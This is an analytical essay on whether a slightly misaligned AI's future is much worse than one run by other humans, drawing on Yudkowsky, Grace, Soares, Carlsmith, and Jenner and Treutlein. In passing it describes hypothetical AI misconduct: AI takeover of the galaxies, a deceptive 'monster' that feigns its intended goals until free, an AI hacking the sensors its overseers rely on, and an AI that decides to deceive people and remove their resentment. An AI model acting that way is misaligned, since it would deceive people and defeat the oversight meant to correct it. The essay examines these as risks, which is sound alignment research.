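# Is a small error in an AI's values much worse than a future shaped by other people's values?

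## What is being compared

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ, by any amount, from the goals its makers or users meant it to have. People who fear such systems often hold that a sufficiently powerful one would bring about a future of almost no worth even if its goals were only slightly off. The claim goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and usually goes by the name "fragility of value". Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that humans differ from one another too, so that an AI whose values fall among theirs may be no worse, by your lights, than other people in charge. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some comparably permanent loss.)

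The question involves three versions of the distant future. In the first, AI systems that learned about human welfare from human examples have a slightly odd idea of it, and they settle the galaxies according to that idea. In the second, humans decide what happens to the galaxies, but you are not one of them and none of them has quite your values. Some want to glorify God, some want as much pleasure as matter can produce, and some want most of the stars left alone. In the third, everything goes the way you would choose after thinking about it for as long as you liked. The third ranks first by definition, so the dispute is over which of the other two is better, and by how much.

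### Utility functions and values on reflection

Comparisons of this kind usually use a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The modeller treats an agent as trying to maximize that number, or its probability-weighted average when the agent is uncertain.

Part of the reason for modelling a powerful agent this way is an argument about coherence. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with and less money. An agent with no such loops in its preferences, given a few further conditions, behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, so a capable system has a reason to fix the loops it finds. Grace accepts that there is some pressure towards coherence but doubts that it reliably leads anywhere sensible. Her example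 agent ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and sets them equal, but is exactly as incoherent as before.

The model also shows why agents with different aims come into conflict. Grace points out that a person who wants everything to be red and a person who wants everything to be a cube could both be content with red cubes until energy runs short. They would then compete for what is left.

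An AI's utility function, like yours, is an idealisation that no real agent fits exactly. Full utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so anything that physically exists is at best what Grace calls a "pseudo-agent", somewhere on a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Humans are some way along that spectrum, but where present language models fall is unsettled. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the pairwise choices of seven models in four areas (religion, animals, countries and policy) and predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, but the paper is about a gap between such utilities and the models' behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies a harder test by checking whether the preferences carry over to new cases. Its results on 100 "ladders" of systematically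 varied choices cast doubt on whether the models have coherent values at all.

The human side of the comparison is idealised in a further way, because what people say they want depends partly on their mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. In a clear sense Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew. A person's values on reflection extend this idea from one missing fact to everything the person might learn or reconsider through long, well-informed thought.

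Yudkowsky uses the word "spread" for cases in which a person's reflection could end in any of several places, and he expects that different possible Freds, given years of education, would write different AIs. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* even denies that people have true values waiting to be found. On this view, extracting values from a human always involves theoretical choices about what counts as the person and which of their conflicting statements to believe. If that is right, your values on reflection are a range without sharp boundaries, and any measurement against them is also imprecise.

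### A score for futures

To say how much worse one future is than another, a ranking is not enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, get quantities out of gambles: the best future is more than twice as good as some other future if an even chance of the best future or extinction beats having the other one for certain. They use the device to measure moral value. The own-values scale puts one person's values on reflection in its place. An empty universe scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. Any other future *F* scores *p* if you would be indifferent between

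- *F* for certain, and
- a gamble that yields the best achievable future with probability *p* and an empty universe with probability 1 − *p*.

Futures worse than an empty universe score below 0. If a gamble with equal chances of *F* and the best achievable future seems to you exactly as good as an empty universe, *F* scores −1. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that some reasonable moral views do not allow futures to be scored this way, and for people who hold those views the scale is at most a rough guide.

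Let *A* be the score you should expect from the future the AI runs, and *H* the score you should expect from the future other humans run. The dispute is about the difference, *H* − *A*, rather than the ratio, because on a scale built from gambles a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. If the AI's future is "ten times worse" than the human one, you might lose a great deal (0.05 instead of 0.5) or almost nothing (0.0001 instead of 0.001).

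People who write about misaligned AI often give reasons to think that *A* is close to 0. The loss compared with the best possible future, 1 − *A*, is then close to 1, but the loss compared with the future you would otherwise have got, *H* − *A*, also depends on *H*. *Better Futures*, published by Forethought, the research organisation where Moorhouse and MacAskill work, uses an illustrative figure on which a future that humanity survives to see is 10% as good as it could be. If *H* is 0.1, you lose 0.1 from an AI that scores 0, and the other 0.9 would have been lost without the AI too. If *H* were 0.9, you would lose nine times as much from the same AI.

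If you assume that the future will turn out either nearly worthless or wonderful, you can easily miss the difference between "far from the best" and "far from what we would have had". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name "Dichotomy" for a version of that assumption, in which the future almost certainly has either close to zero value or one specific, very high value. Anyone who adds that human control secures the high value has set *H* near 1 without arguing for it, and will treat the two descriptions as equivalent.

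A future can score low without being bleak. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, at peace on a restored Earth and perhaps beyond it, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. If scale matters enough, that world could still fall far short of the best future, since a flourishing galaxy might be worth billions of times more than a single flourishing solar system. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* similarly says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could be wildly better than the world today. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge an awkward consequence of this way of scoring futures. If the best future is more than twice as good as common-sense utopia, you ought to prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia,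 which few people find obvious.

### What "slightly different" can mean

"Slightly different values" is ambiguous, and the arguments on each side tend to rely on different readings of it.

A small error in values can mean a small change in weights. Grace asks whether the feared disaster is an AI that values satisfaction slightly more, relative to joy, than it should. Suppose that only joy and satisfaction have value, that a unit of resources produces one unit of either, and that you weight joy at 1.05 and satisfaction at 1 while the AI does the reverse. You would use all the resources for joy, and the AI uses them all for satisfaction. By your values, its future is still worth about 95% as much (1/1.05) as the one you would have chosen, even though it contains no joy.

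A small error can also mean a missing component. Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is an agent that shares all human values except boredom, and so might replay one perfect moment forever. One weight has gone to zero, and how much is lost depends on how the parts of value combine. In the sum with joy and satisfaction, an AI that ignored satisfaction would fill the universe with joy, which is what you wanted most, so you would lose nothing, but if joy were valuable only alongside satisfaction, you would lose everything.

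Two sets of values may also agree only on familiar cases. Hedonists think a good life consists of pleasant experience, others think it consists of getting what one wants, and others favour a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that these theories now have much the same practical implications, because money, health and education serve all of them, but that the implications would differ for a civilisation able to design new kinds of beings. It might build machines that feel bliss and do nothing else. A hedonist could welcome this, while someone who values friendship and knowledge would consider it a near-total loss. Grace, Young and Hart, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), give the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work against poverty today but would each be appalled by what the other did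 with unlimited power. The values of such people may be very far apart, even if they have so far noticed only small disagreements.

We learn little from being told that an AI is "only a distance *d* from human values" unless we also know the direction. Grace adds in a note that the tolerable distance could be zero along some dimensions and large along others.

### Which other humans?

*H* is just as slippery, because "humans other than you" covers several arrangements, and writers often slide from one to another.

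Humanity might decide jointly. In Yudkowsky's elaborate 2004 proposal, an AI works out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it acts where those wishes cohere. Strength of feeling counts as well as numbers, so a firm, clear wish of 10% of humanity could offset a faint, muddled preference of 60%. Simpler versions include voting, bargaining and dividing up resources. In all of them, your own values have at least a little weight.

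Or a typical human might be in charge, someone chosen at random, allowed to reflect, and then given control of the galaxies. Your values would count only if that person happened to share them. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith is wary of dwelling on this thought experiment, but he thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal.

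One human who seized power is a separate case from a person chosen at random. They wanted absolute control and did whatever it took to get it, and both facts are evidence about what they would do next. Carlsmith uses Stalin as his example when he considers which humans would shape the future badly.

People who agree on the facts can still give different answers to "is it worse than other humans?" because they compare the AI with different humans. Suppose you score the future 0.5 if humanity decides jointly, 0.2 under a typical human, 0.05 under a human who seized power, and 0.1 under the AI. The AI's future is then much worse than the one humanity decides jointly, somewhat worse than the typical human's, and better than the usurper's.

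Everyday experience of other people is a poor guide to the two cases in which one person rules. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion already mentioned maintains that what Alice ordinarily does rarely harms a random Bob, even by Bob's own judgment on reflection, but accepts that Bob might be horrified by what Alice would do as dictator of the universe. Carlsmith's explanation is that people live under checks and balances, so they seldom have to find out what any one of them would do with unlimited power.

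### Killing people is a separate question

The comparison concerns the value of the long-run future. A takeover, meaning the seizure of decisive and lasting control over the world by an AI system or a small group of humans, could also kill or dispossess the people alive at the time. Carlsmith keeps the two matters apart, with good reason. An AI might spare everyone and leave them the Earth but waste every other star, while a human conqueror might murder millions and then create a wonderful future. The deaths of everyone now living could barely register on a scale of galaxies and billions of years, but it would be monstrous to infer that they do not matter. It is cleaner to compare *A* with *H* as if both futures had come about equally peacefully, and to weigh any violence separately. Someone who concluded that *A* equals *H* would still have every reason to resist an AI that meant to kill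 them.

### The step under test

Grace sets out the standard argument for AI risk in three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If the systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad as an empty universe, by human lights.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it, whether suddenly or by degrees.

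The comparison with other humans tests only part of step 2. Grace lists three reasons people give for that step. First, useful goals that are not deadly are hard to find, because most goals give an agent a reason to control everything and because value is fragile. Second, deadly goals can be useful for a while. An AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it could pursue revenue in ways that harm everyone. Third, nobody knows how to reliably give a system a chosen goal, so training may leave it with a quite different one. The comparison bears directly only on the fragility of value. It hardly matters how bad a near miss would be if training can produce goals that are nowhere near human ones.

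Step 2 also uses an empty universe as its benchmark and "human lights" as its standard of judgment, as though all humans would give the same verdict. If you judge by your own values instead, the step becomes the claim that *A* is close to 0. But *H* could be close to 0 as well. The argument for AI risk would then still be sound, but in the long run you would have nearly as much to fear from other people as from AI.

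## The view that a small error in an AI's values loses nearly everything

The best-known statement of this view is Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Morals are what people care about, and metamorals are the standards they use to revise what they care about, as when someone drops a prejudice because it conflicts with their sense of fairness. He says the full defence takes up about three-quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, so the essay is mostly conclusion and examples.

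The examples rest on the idea that good things such as friendship and music exist because there are creatures who want them and act to get them. If no powerful agent wanted friendship, it would survive only where it happened to be useful for something else. *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why usefulness is unlikely to save much. The human brain does each of its jobs in one of many possible ways, and rarely the best one, just as neurons are not the fastest possible computers and blood carries less oxygen than a fluid could. An AI that needed only the job done would use a better mechanism, and whatever people treasure about the human one would be lost unless the AI also wanted it for its own sake.

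### Futures with one thing missing

Suppose the agent that lacks only boredom replays an experience that is wonderful. By your values, the first run adds a great deal, the tenth somewhat less, and the millionth almost nothing. The agent's score rises by the same amount every time, so it never has a reason to stop. A galaxy full of replays would then be worth little more to you than one room where the experience had happened a few times.

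Yudkowsky argues that even if boredom is useful, a capable mind need not have the human kind, because a mind that balances exploring and exploiting efficiently eventually stops exploring. For example, someone who wants the best dinner in a city tries restaurants until another is unlikely to beat the best one so far, then eats at that one every night. Human boredom makes people seek novelty for its own sake. The argument works best for an agent without rivals. If many competing minds kept changing the environment, exploring would remain useful, and minds that had stopped learning might lose out to those that had not.

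Even an AI with something like boredom could have the wrong kind. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, also from January 2009, points out that you would not want to get bored with breathing. According to a summary of the essay that MinibearRex (2013) reposted, you do want to get bored with one level of a video game, and you don't want it to count as a different game just because its pixels change shade. An AI that stopped being bored whenever the shade changed would produce nearly the same future as an AI that never got bored.

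Yudkowsky's next example is a mind that knows which feelings humans most enjoy but lacks the idea that the feelings should be about anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. It even feels that every day is full of novelty. The mind gives itself these feelings, much as the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined "experience machine" would give them to a person. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

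The reverse error is to leave out experience. An agent might value discovery, art and cooperation but not care whether anyone is aware of them. It would keep making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not quite know whether this is possible, because he does not fully understand consciousness.

*In Praise of Boredom* gives a slightly different list. If Yudkowsky had to name a few qualities such that losing any one would lose most of the expected value of the future, he would start with sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He calls drawing up such a list a fool's errand, but he also says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few things. So he does not require a copy of human nature in every detail.

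He thinks that several of the possible changes, though not all, would each be enough to destroy nearly all value. If joy were valuable only alongside satisfaction, for example, losing satisfaction would also make joy worthless. How persuasive his examples are depends on whether you think the parts of value combine in this way. Most people would probably consider a universe without experience worthless, but someone who thinks bliss is just as good the millionth time will rate the universe without boredom highly.

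### Mutated happiness

At other times Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines mutating an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, and says that the value an AI would create by following the mutated version "falls off rapidly". A thousand bytes is 8,000 binary digits, so 8,000 different specifications are one digit away from the right one, and possibly only a few of them remove a whole ingredient of happiness. The claim therefore covers more than the examples, which Grace regards as very particular kinds of small difference.

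An optimiser can turn a small mistake into a large one because it looks for whatever scores highest, and that may be a case nobody had in mind. Suppose the correct specification counts pleasure only in minds above a certain level of complexity, the level at which consciousness begins, and the AI's version sets that level 1% too low. An AI that maximises pleasure per unit of energy will build the simplest minds that qualify, so it will fill the galaxies with minds that fall just short of consciousness, and the 1% error loses all the value. If instead there is no sharp threshold and a mind's pleasure matters in proportion to its complexity, the same AI, building minds 1% simpler, might lose only about 1% of the value.

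So how fast value falls depends on what the mutation changes, which we can't infer much about from the length of the specification. One wrong digit can garble the rest of a compressed file, while in an uncompressed photograph it changes the colour of one dot. Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for rapid decline is extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that agree on ordinary cases diverge when one is pushed to its extreme. He does not think it shows that a utility function must be exactly right, since someone would first have to explain when and why the measures diverge.

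Yudkowsky requires exactly the right values of one kind of AI, the kind that humans cannot correct. Carlsmith quotes his description of a "Sovereign", an AI that would optimise all the future galaxies without accepting human input, and which would be safe only if it wanted exactly what we would want on reflection. The alternative is a "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off even though its goals differ slightly from theirs. A small error in a corrigible AI need not be permanent, so the fear is about errors that become fixed when an AI takes control.

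### Why other humans seem a smaller worry

If tiny differences in values can ruin the future, other people's values might ruin it too. Yudkowsky is less worried about them mainly because of an argument from genetics. In a 2008 essay on the psychological unity of humankind, he draws on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argued that complex biological machinery must be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually.

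Suppose an organ needs six genes working together, and each gene is present, independently, in 10% of the population. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Sex also reshuffles the genes in every generation, so that person's children will probably lack the full set. Natural selection therefore has to spread one gene to nearly everyone before a second gene that depends on it can become useful. As a result, people can differ in height or temper, but they all have livers of the same design, and by the same argument they all have the machinery for joy, grief, sympathy and boredom.

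If the fatal errors are missing parts, this is a good reason to think that hardly any human has them. It is a weaker reason to think that humans want the same things, because the argument is mainly about people's psychological capacities, and upbringing influences what those capacities attach to. For example, two soldiers with the same capacity for loyalty can be loyal to opposing armies.

Reflection might bring people's values closer together. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for acting on humanity's joint wishes, starts from actual human minds, so the values it extrapolates would already include boredom and sympathy, as well as the standards by which people criticise their own values. But the AI would act only where people's wishes agree, so it could do less for anyone the more those wishes still conflicted after reflection.

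Another reason holders of the view give human disagreements less attention is that nobody yet knows how to aim an AI at anyone's values. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considers what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He answers that it would cover the solar system in tiny copies of the Qur'an, and that this is the same outcome as the tiny smiley faces he expects from well-meaning academics. Carlsmith says the typical response to people who ask whose values an AI should have is that they are fighting over a poisoned banana. This is a sensible point about what to work on first, but it is not evidence about how good a future other humans would make if they learned to aim an AI, so it gives no reason to revise *H*.

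### How a tangled mind would settle its goals

Soares thinks that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of the values an AI will end up with. You might expect an AI to pick up human values, or something close, because people train it on human writing and reward it for behaving well. But in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Soares predicts that the first minds humanity makes will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", made of connected makeshift parts with no clearly separate goal. He expects that as such a mind becomes more capable, it will notice conflicts between its parts and start to resolve them. What it finally wants will depend on the details of how it does this.

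Suppose training has left an AI with a drive to please people and a drive to tell them the truth, and it meets a case where it cannot do both. It might decide that pleasing people is worthwhile only when the pleasure rests on the truth. Or it might decide that truth matters only because people resent being deceived, and so it could remove the resentment and keep deceiving them. Both resolutions are consistent, and either could fit everything the AI did in training.

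Yudkowsky argues that more intelligence would not lead the AI to the right resolution. When an agent has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and it has to change the belief. Having a goal that humans would dislike doesn't force a similar correction. He says there are "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning different sets of values that an agent would keep after examining them by its own standards. Two equally intelligent agents could therefore agree about all the facts and still want quite different futures.

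Carlsmith objects that human minds are tangled too, and that humans also resolve their conflicts in ways that depend on small details. A defender of the view has to say that humans begin reflection much closer to one another than to any AI, and that where they begin largely determines where they end up. The genetic argument supports the first claim. But if the outcome is as sensitive to details as Soares says, people who begin close together may still end up far apart.

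### The charge of parochialism

Some people find this view narrow-minded, because our distant descendants, biological or artificial, may find great value in their own goals, and perhaps we should let them pursue those goals. Soares replies in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that he would count a future full of weird artificial or alien minds as a win if they were having their own sort of fun, even if he could hardly understand it. But he expects AI to make the future bleak, with no fun or wonder of any sort.

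Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2009. He thinks that if things go right, the future will hold a galactic civilisation of beings nothing like us, with pleasures and ambitions we can't comprehend. But the wish for such a future is a human value, and only some humans have it. An AI that maximises paperclips will not make room for strange and interesting minds unless they help it make paperclips. So if you give up your own values in the name of tolerance, you can't count on the values that replace them to be tolerant. Even judging that a change in values would be an improvement requires a standard, and that standard is among the values you would be giving up.

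This seems right as a reply to the charge of parochialism, but it does not show that the AI's future would be bleak. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the literal claim trivially true but objects to the suggestion that an AI would care nothing at all for humans, because humans care at least a little about what weaker creatures want. Soares paraphrases the argument as saying that someone who has seen one kind of mind, and found some concern for others in it, might start with a 50% chance that the same will happen in AI. Learning how human concern arose might lower that to 10%, but it shouldn't lower it to 0.1%.

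One commenter doubts that such kindness would survive if an AI reflected at length and then optimised on a cosmic scale. The AI might prefer to care for new minds that it found more appealing than the existing ones. Another replies that an agent with any kindness would foresee a horrifying result and avoid it. The first commenter answers that the process need not seem horrifying to the agent going through it. As a human example, he says that many people in the effective altruism movement have come to endorse hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, through reflection that he finds deeply horrifying.

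A slightly kind AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to human welfare might give everyone now living a pleasant life. But if the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources used well, this would add only a trillionth to *A*.

### Humans, aliens and misaligned AI

Soares made the comparison more explicit in 2022, when he rated how the future would go if humans, aliens or a misaligned AI had superintelligence, or if nobody built it. His top category, "Strong Utopia", requires at least 95% of the future's potential value, and he defined the lower ones by comparison with concrete scenarios. He described his probabilities as very rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. He put the chance of utopia at 100% if humans succeed in directing a superintelligence at what they would ideally want.

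He also concluded that solving the alignment problem is very important, and that humanity should not give up on superintelligence for good, rely on a more evolution-like way of producing AI, or destroy itself in the hope that aliens will settle its part of the universe instead.

Aliens might share more of our values than an AI would, because evolution puts them through some of the same pressures that shaped us. Yudkowsky's rough estimates gave an evolved alien species a high probability of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium probability of human-style boredom and a low probability of a sense of humour. For an AI that had improved itself from a soup of code, or that careless programmers had pushed past some threshold of competence, his estimates for the same traits were medium, low and low. On Christiano's reading of a longer argument by Yudkowsky, aliens might have a 5% chance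 of being nice and machine-learning systems roughly no chance.

The 100% figure is of limited use for comparing an AI with *other* humans. It applies once humans have aimed a superintelligence at what they would *ideally* want, and by then most of the difficulty is over. It doesn't cover a future run by a typical human, or by a usurper, whose ideals might be far from yours. *Losing the Future* is more tentative about people in general, saying that humans would "presumably" choose a future with consciousness, people who care about one another, and a complicated happiness tied to the events of their lives.

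### What the view has to show

A slightly misaligned AI is much worse than other humans only if *A* is close to 0 and *H* is well above it. But the claim about mutated happiness would probably lower *H* as well as *A*. If nearly any small change to a set of values loses nearly everything, the differences between people's values probably do too.

The claim about missing components is easier to reconcile with a high *H*, because humans share most of their emotional machinery. But the view then holds only if an AI's values would lack a component of ours, rather than just weigh joy and satisfaction a little differently. An AI trained on human writing will know a great deal about boredom, friendship and consciousness, and a defender of this view must show that it would still not want them, or would stop wanting them after reflection. Soares's argument makes this a serious possibility but includes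 no estimate of how often it would happen.

A defender of this view must also show that human differences stay harmless when someone has unlimited power to act on them. A ruler who shares our capacity for boredom could still decide, after long thought, that boredom is a defect and that the best future is one perfect moment repeated forever.

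## The view that an AI within the human range is no worse than other people

The case that a slightly misaligned AI might do no harm, compared with what you should otherwise expect, starts from human disagreement. Grace thinks that people would probably still want somewhat different things however long they reflected. If so, "human values" is not a single point in the space of possible values but a region. Call it the human range. Her argument then runs as follows:

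1. The values on reflection of different humans fall at different places within the human range.
2. An AI that misses the values its makers intended might still land inside the range.
3. If it does, its future is no worse in expectation, by your values, than one determined by humans other than you.
4. So some amount of misalignment is probably fine, and the question is how much.

She makes an exception for people who expected a share of the future themselves and would lose it to the AI. Everyone else would be leaving the future to someone who doesn't quite agree with them, with or without the AI. She concludes that a pessimist has to show that an AI's values would be too far off, not just that nobody can align an AI perfectly, and nobody knows how large an error would be too large.

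Even if this argument is right, the AI's future could be bad. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Grace says it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks good. That could also happen if humans shaped the future.

The first step is open to doubt. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, raise the possibility that human values are reasonably similar, perhaps after extensive reflection. If so, the human range is small, and other people's futures would be worth a lot to you, but an AI would need very accurate training for its values to fall within that range. If the range is large, an AI's values can easily fall within it, but *H* is lower. The range can be both easy to reach and good by your values only if value falls slowly across a wide range, and the argument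 doesn't establish that.

### Two further regions

Grace extends the argument to a single person. Your own reflection could lead you to any of several conclusions, so a slightly misaligned AI might want exactly what some version of you would have wanted.

This is less comforting than it sounds, because another version of you might regard that AI's future as an almost total loss. But the extension does show that you already run this risk whenever you reflect.

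Her other extension covers agents whose values fall outside the human range but who behave acceptably because of incentives. Particularly evil people, for example, mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. She grants that this wider region of values is probably smaller for more capable creatures. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 wiki page of which she is the primary author, still calls it "arguably larger" than the region containing most human values.

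But incentives only work on an agent that others can reward or punish, and nobody could do either to an AI that already controlled the galaxies. The wider region may help to prevent a takeover, but it does little to raise *A* after one.

### How far training misses

Whether an AI falls within the human range depends on how far its values are from the ones its makers intended. Grace calls this distance *d* and names two things that could make it large.

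One is that training uses a finite number of examples. Many functions fit the same examples but differ on other cases, so the AI will not learn exactly the right one. The other is that training might accidentally create what she calls a "monster", a system with some quite different goal that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to act. You could then infer almost nothing about its goal from its good behaviour. The goal could be nearly anything, and *d* would probably be unacceptably large.

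If developers can avoid creating such a system, she finds it plausible that *d* is very small. Humans also seem to learn much of what they value from examples, so the differences among humans come from a similar process and might be similar in size. Developers could make the AI's learning more accurate than a child's, for instance by using more data.

I don't put much weight on the comparison with children, because they learn with brains of nearly the same design as ours and an AI does not.

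The same examples could lead the AI to values that no human would hold. More data also reduces only one kind of error. If people rating an AI's answers tend to reward flattery, more ratings will teach it to flatter them more precisely. A commenter on Grace's essay adds that an AI would have to learn values from behaviour, which includes people's errors and accidents, whereas people use their values partly to correct their behaviour.

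Grace's recent writing is more pessimistic. In *AI*, an essay on why this technology is more worrying than earlier ones, Grace (2026) describes the coming AI agents as "alien" and says we do not know what their values are or how different they are from ours. Experiments that fit utilities to language models' choices have not settled this. Yet she also expects most of the new supply of thinking to go to agents whose values are not conducive to a long future of human flourishing. That is hard to reconcile with a very small *d*, although she does not withdraw the argument about the human range.

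### Faces with noses

Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's use of the word "fragile". His example, an agent without boredom, lacks a whole component of human values. She thinks this implies little about smaller errors, which are the relevant kind for an AI trained on a lot of data to mimic something. Human faces would also be fragile by that standard, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all.

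But image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. She shows eight computer-generated portraits, which she says she did not cherry-pick, and reports that almost none of the faces on the website they come from are blatantly misshapen. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people remembered the conclusion without updating it for deep learning.

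She returned to the subject in a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds*, where she said that the badness of AI goals was perhaps the part of the argument she felt most hopeful about. One of the hosts mentioned the old stories in which you ask a genie to get you to a café as fast as possible and the fastest way kills you. Grace replied that present systems are more like a genie that has watched you have a good trip to the café many times and then repeats it.

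### The most facelike image

The usual objection to the analogy is that producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image that scores highest on a learned measure of how much an image looks like a face. An image generator does the first task by turning random numbers into a picture resembling the ones it trained on. Those were ordinary faces, so the result is usually an ordinary face.

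The second task needs a program that scores how facelike any image is, and a search for the image with the highest score. The program may be reliable on photographs and still give absurdly high scores to a few strange patterns of dots. Suppose it makes this mistake on one image in a billion. You would almost certainly not see a mistake among a hundred images, but a search through a trillion would include about a thousand. If any of them outscores every real face, the search will return one of them instead of a face.

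Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, made this objection in an October 2022 reply to Grace. They said that the faces show only that AI can produce more examples of something it has already seen, and that this is not enough for superhuman performance, which has no examples to copy. The obvious alternative is to search for whatever a learned score rates highest, but the scores that current systems learn are not very reliable under such a search.

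So how well the analogy holds depends on how an AI would use what it had learned about human values. An AI that did what a decent person would typically do would be like the image generator, and Grace's doubts about whether AI systems will be utility maximisers give some reason to expect this. An AI that scored possible futures and chose the best would be like the search, and the worry about small errors is mainly about this kind of AI. People who want a cure for every disease will have a reason to build an AI of this second kind, since imitating doctors would not be enough.

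In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace answered that if the maximised image doesn't look anything like what you wanted and another image does, you will presumably use the other one. She added that she was "somewhat confused" about the objection. Her answer seems right for pictures, because you can look at a picture before using it and almost anyone can tell whether it shows a face. You can't inspect a galaxy's future like that, and a plan may look good mainly because the AI searched for plans that look good. The commenter on Grace's essay suggests that AI probably makes so few mistakes with faces because they are easier to test than futures.

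### Errors that are small almost everywhere

Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that some small differences in utility functions are harmless, and they give a condition under which this is certain. Let *U*(*s*) be the value of an outcome *s* by the right utility function and *U*′(*s*) its value by the AI's, and suppose that the two never differ by more than *ε*. If *b* is the best outcome and *c* is the one the AI chooses, then

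*U*(*c*) ≥ *U*′(*c*) − *ε* ≥ *U*′(*b*) − *ε* ≥ *U*(*b*) − 2*ε*.

The middle step holds because the AI chose *c*, so it must rate *c* at least as highly as *b*. If an AI never misjudged any future by more than 0.01 on the own-values scale, the future it chose would therefore score at most 0.02 below the best one available to it.

But the condition has to hold for every possible outcome, and Jenner and Treutlein expect a different pattern of errors. They think an AI's utility function could be nearly perfect in simple situations that humans understand and completely wrong in others. Their main example is an AI that hacks the sensors people use to watch the world, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If people train the AI by rewarding results that look good to them, they would reward this hack just as they would reward a result that was actually good. A powerful optimiser would seek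 out such exceptions, as in extremal Goodhart.

For the same reason, they do not think the main difficulty is the finite number of examples. An AI could learn perfectly what people would say when asked to compare any two outcomes and still be unsafe if it optimised for those answers, because people can be fooled. Knowing that people would object would not help either, unless the AI's goals depended on that knowledge. They also point out that Grace gives no real argument that systems that hide their goals are unlikely. They expect goals that differ from the trained ones to be a big problem without specific countermeasures, though they are less sure how hard the countermeasures would be to find.

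Their treatment of human differences is less convincing. They say these differences seem closer to the harmless kind, because presumably all humans would dislike the hacked sensors if they knew about them. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to think an AI could appear to be inside the human range while being outside it. But it doesn't follow that humans differ by at most a small *ε* about everything else. A hedonist and a lover of knowledge can both object to hacked sensors and still disagree about the value of a galaxy of blissful machines.

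### Where in the range the AI falls

Even if an AI's values fall within the human range, the claim that it is no worse than other people "in expectation" rests on an assumption about where in that range they are likely to fall. For a typical human, *H* is the average score of the futures that different people would create, with each person counted equally. *A* is the average score over the values that the AI might turn out to have. The two averages are sure to be equal only if the AI is as likely to have any given set of values as a person chosen at random.

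For example, suppose that 90% of people would create a future you score at 0.3, and the other 10% would create one you score at 0.01. A future created by a randomly chosen person would score 0.271 on average. An AI certain to resemble the majority would create a future that scores slightly higher, at 0.3, but an AI certain to resemble the minority would create one that scores 0.01, even though it is also within the human range.

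We have little reason to expect an AI's values to be a random draw from the human range. Developers choose the training examples and the people who rate the answers, and the commenter on Grace's essay worries that an AI could adopt values close to its creators' and ignore those of a large part of humanity. That would be good for people who agree with the creators. Competition could also affect the result. AI Impacts notes that different groups can build systems with different goals, and that the more successful systems may come to dominate, but the safer ones may not be cheaper or more profitable.

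The view also depends on what counts as inside the human range. Some hedonists don't care whether an experience is real, and some ascetics don't care whether it is pleasant. An AI that combined these two attitudes would have only attitudes that humans have, but it might want nothing that either the hedonist or the ascetic wants. If the human range includes every combination of human attitudes, it contains values that no human has, and an AI with those values could be much worse than any person.

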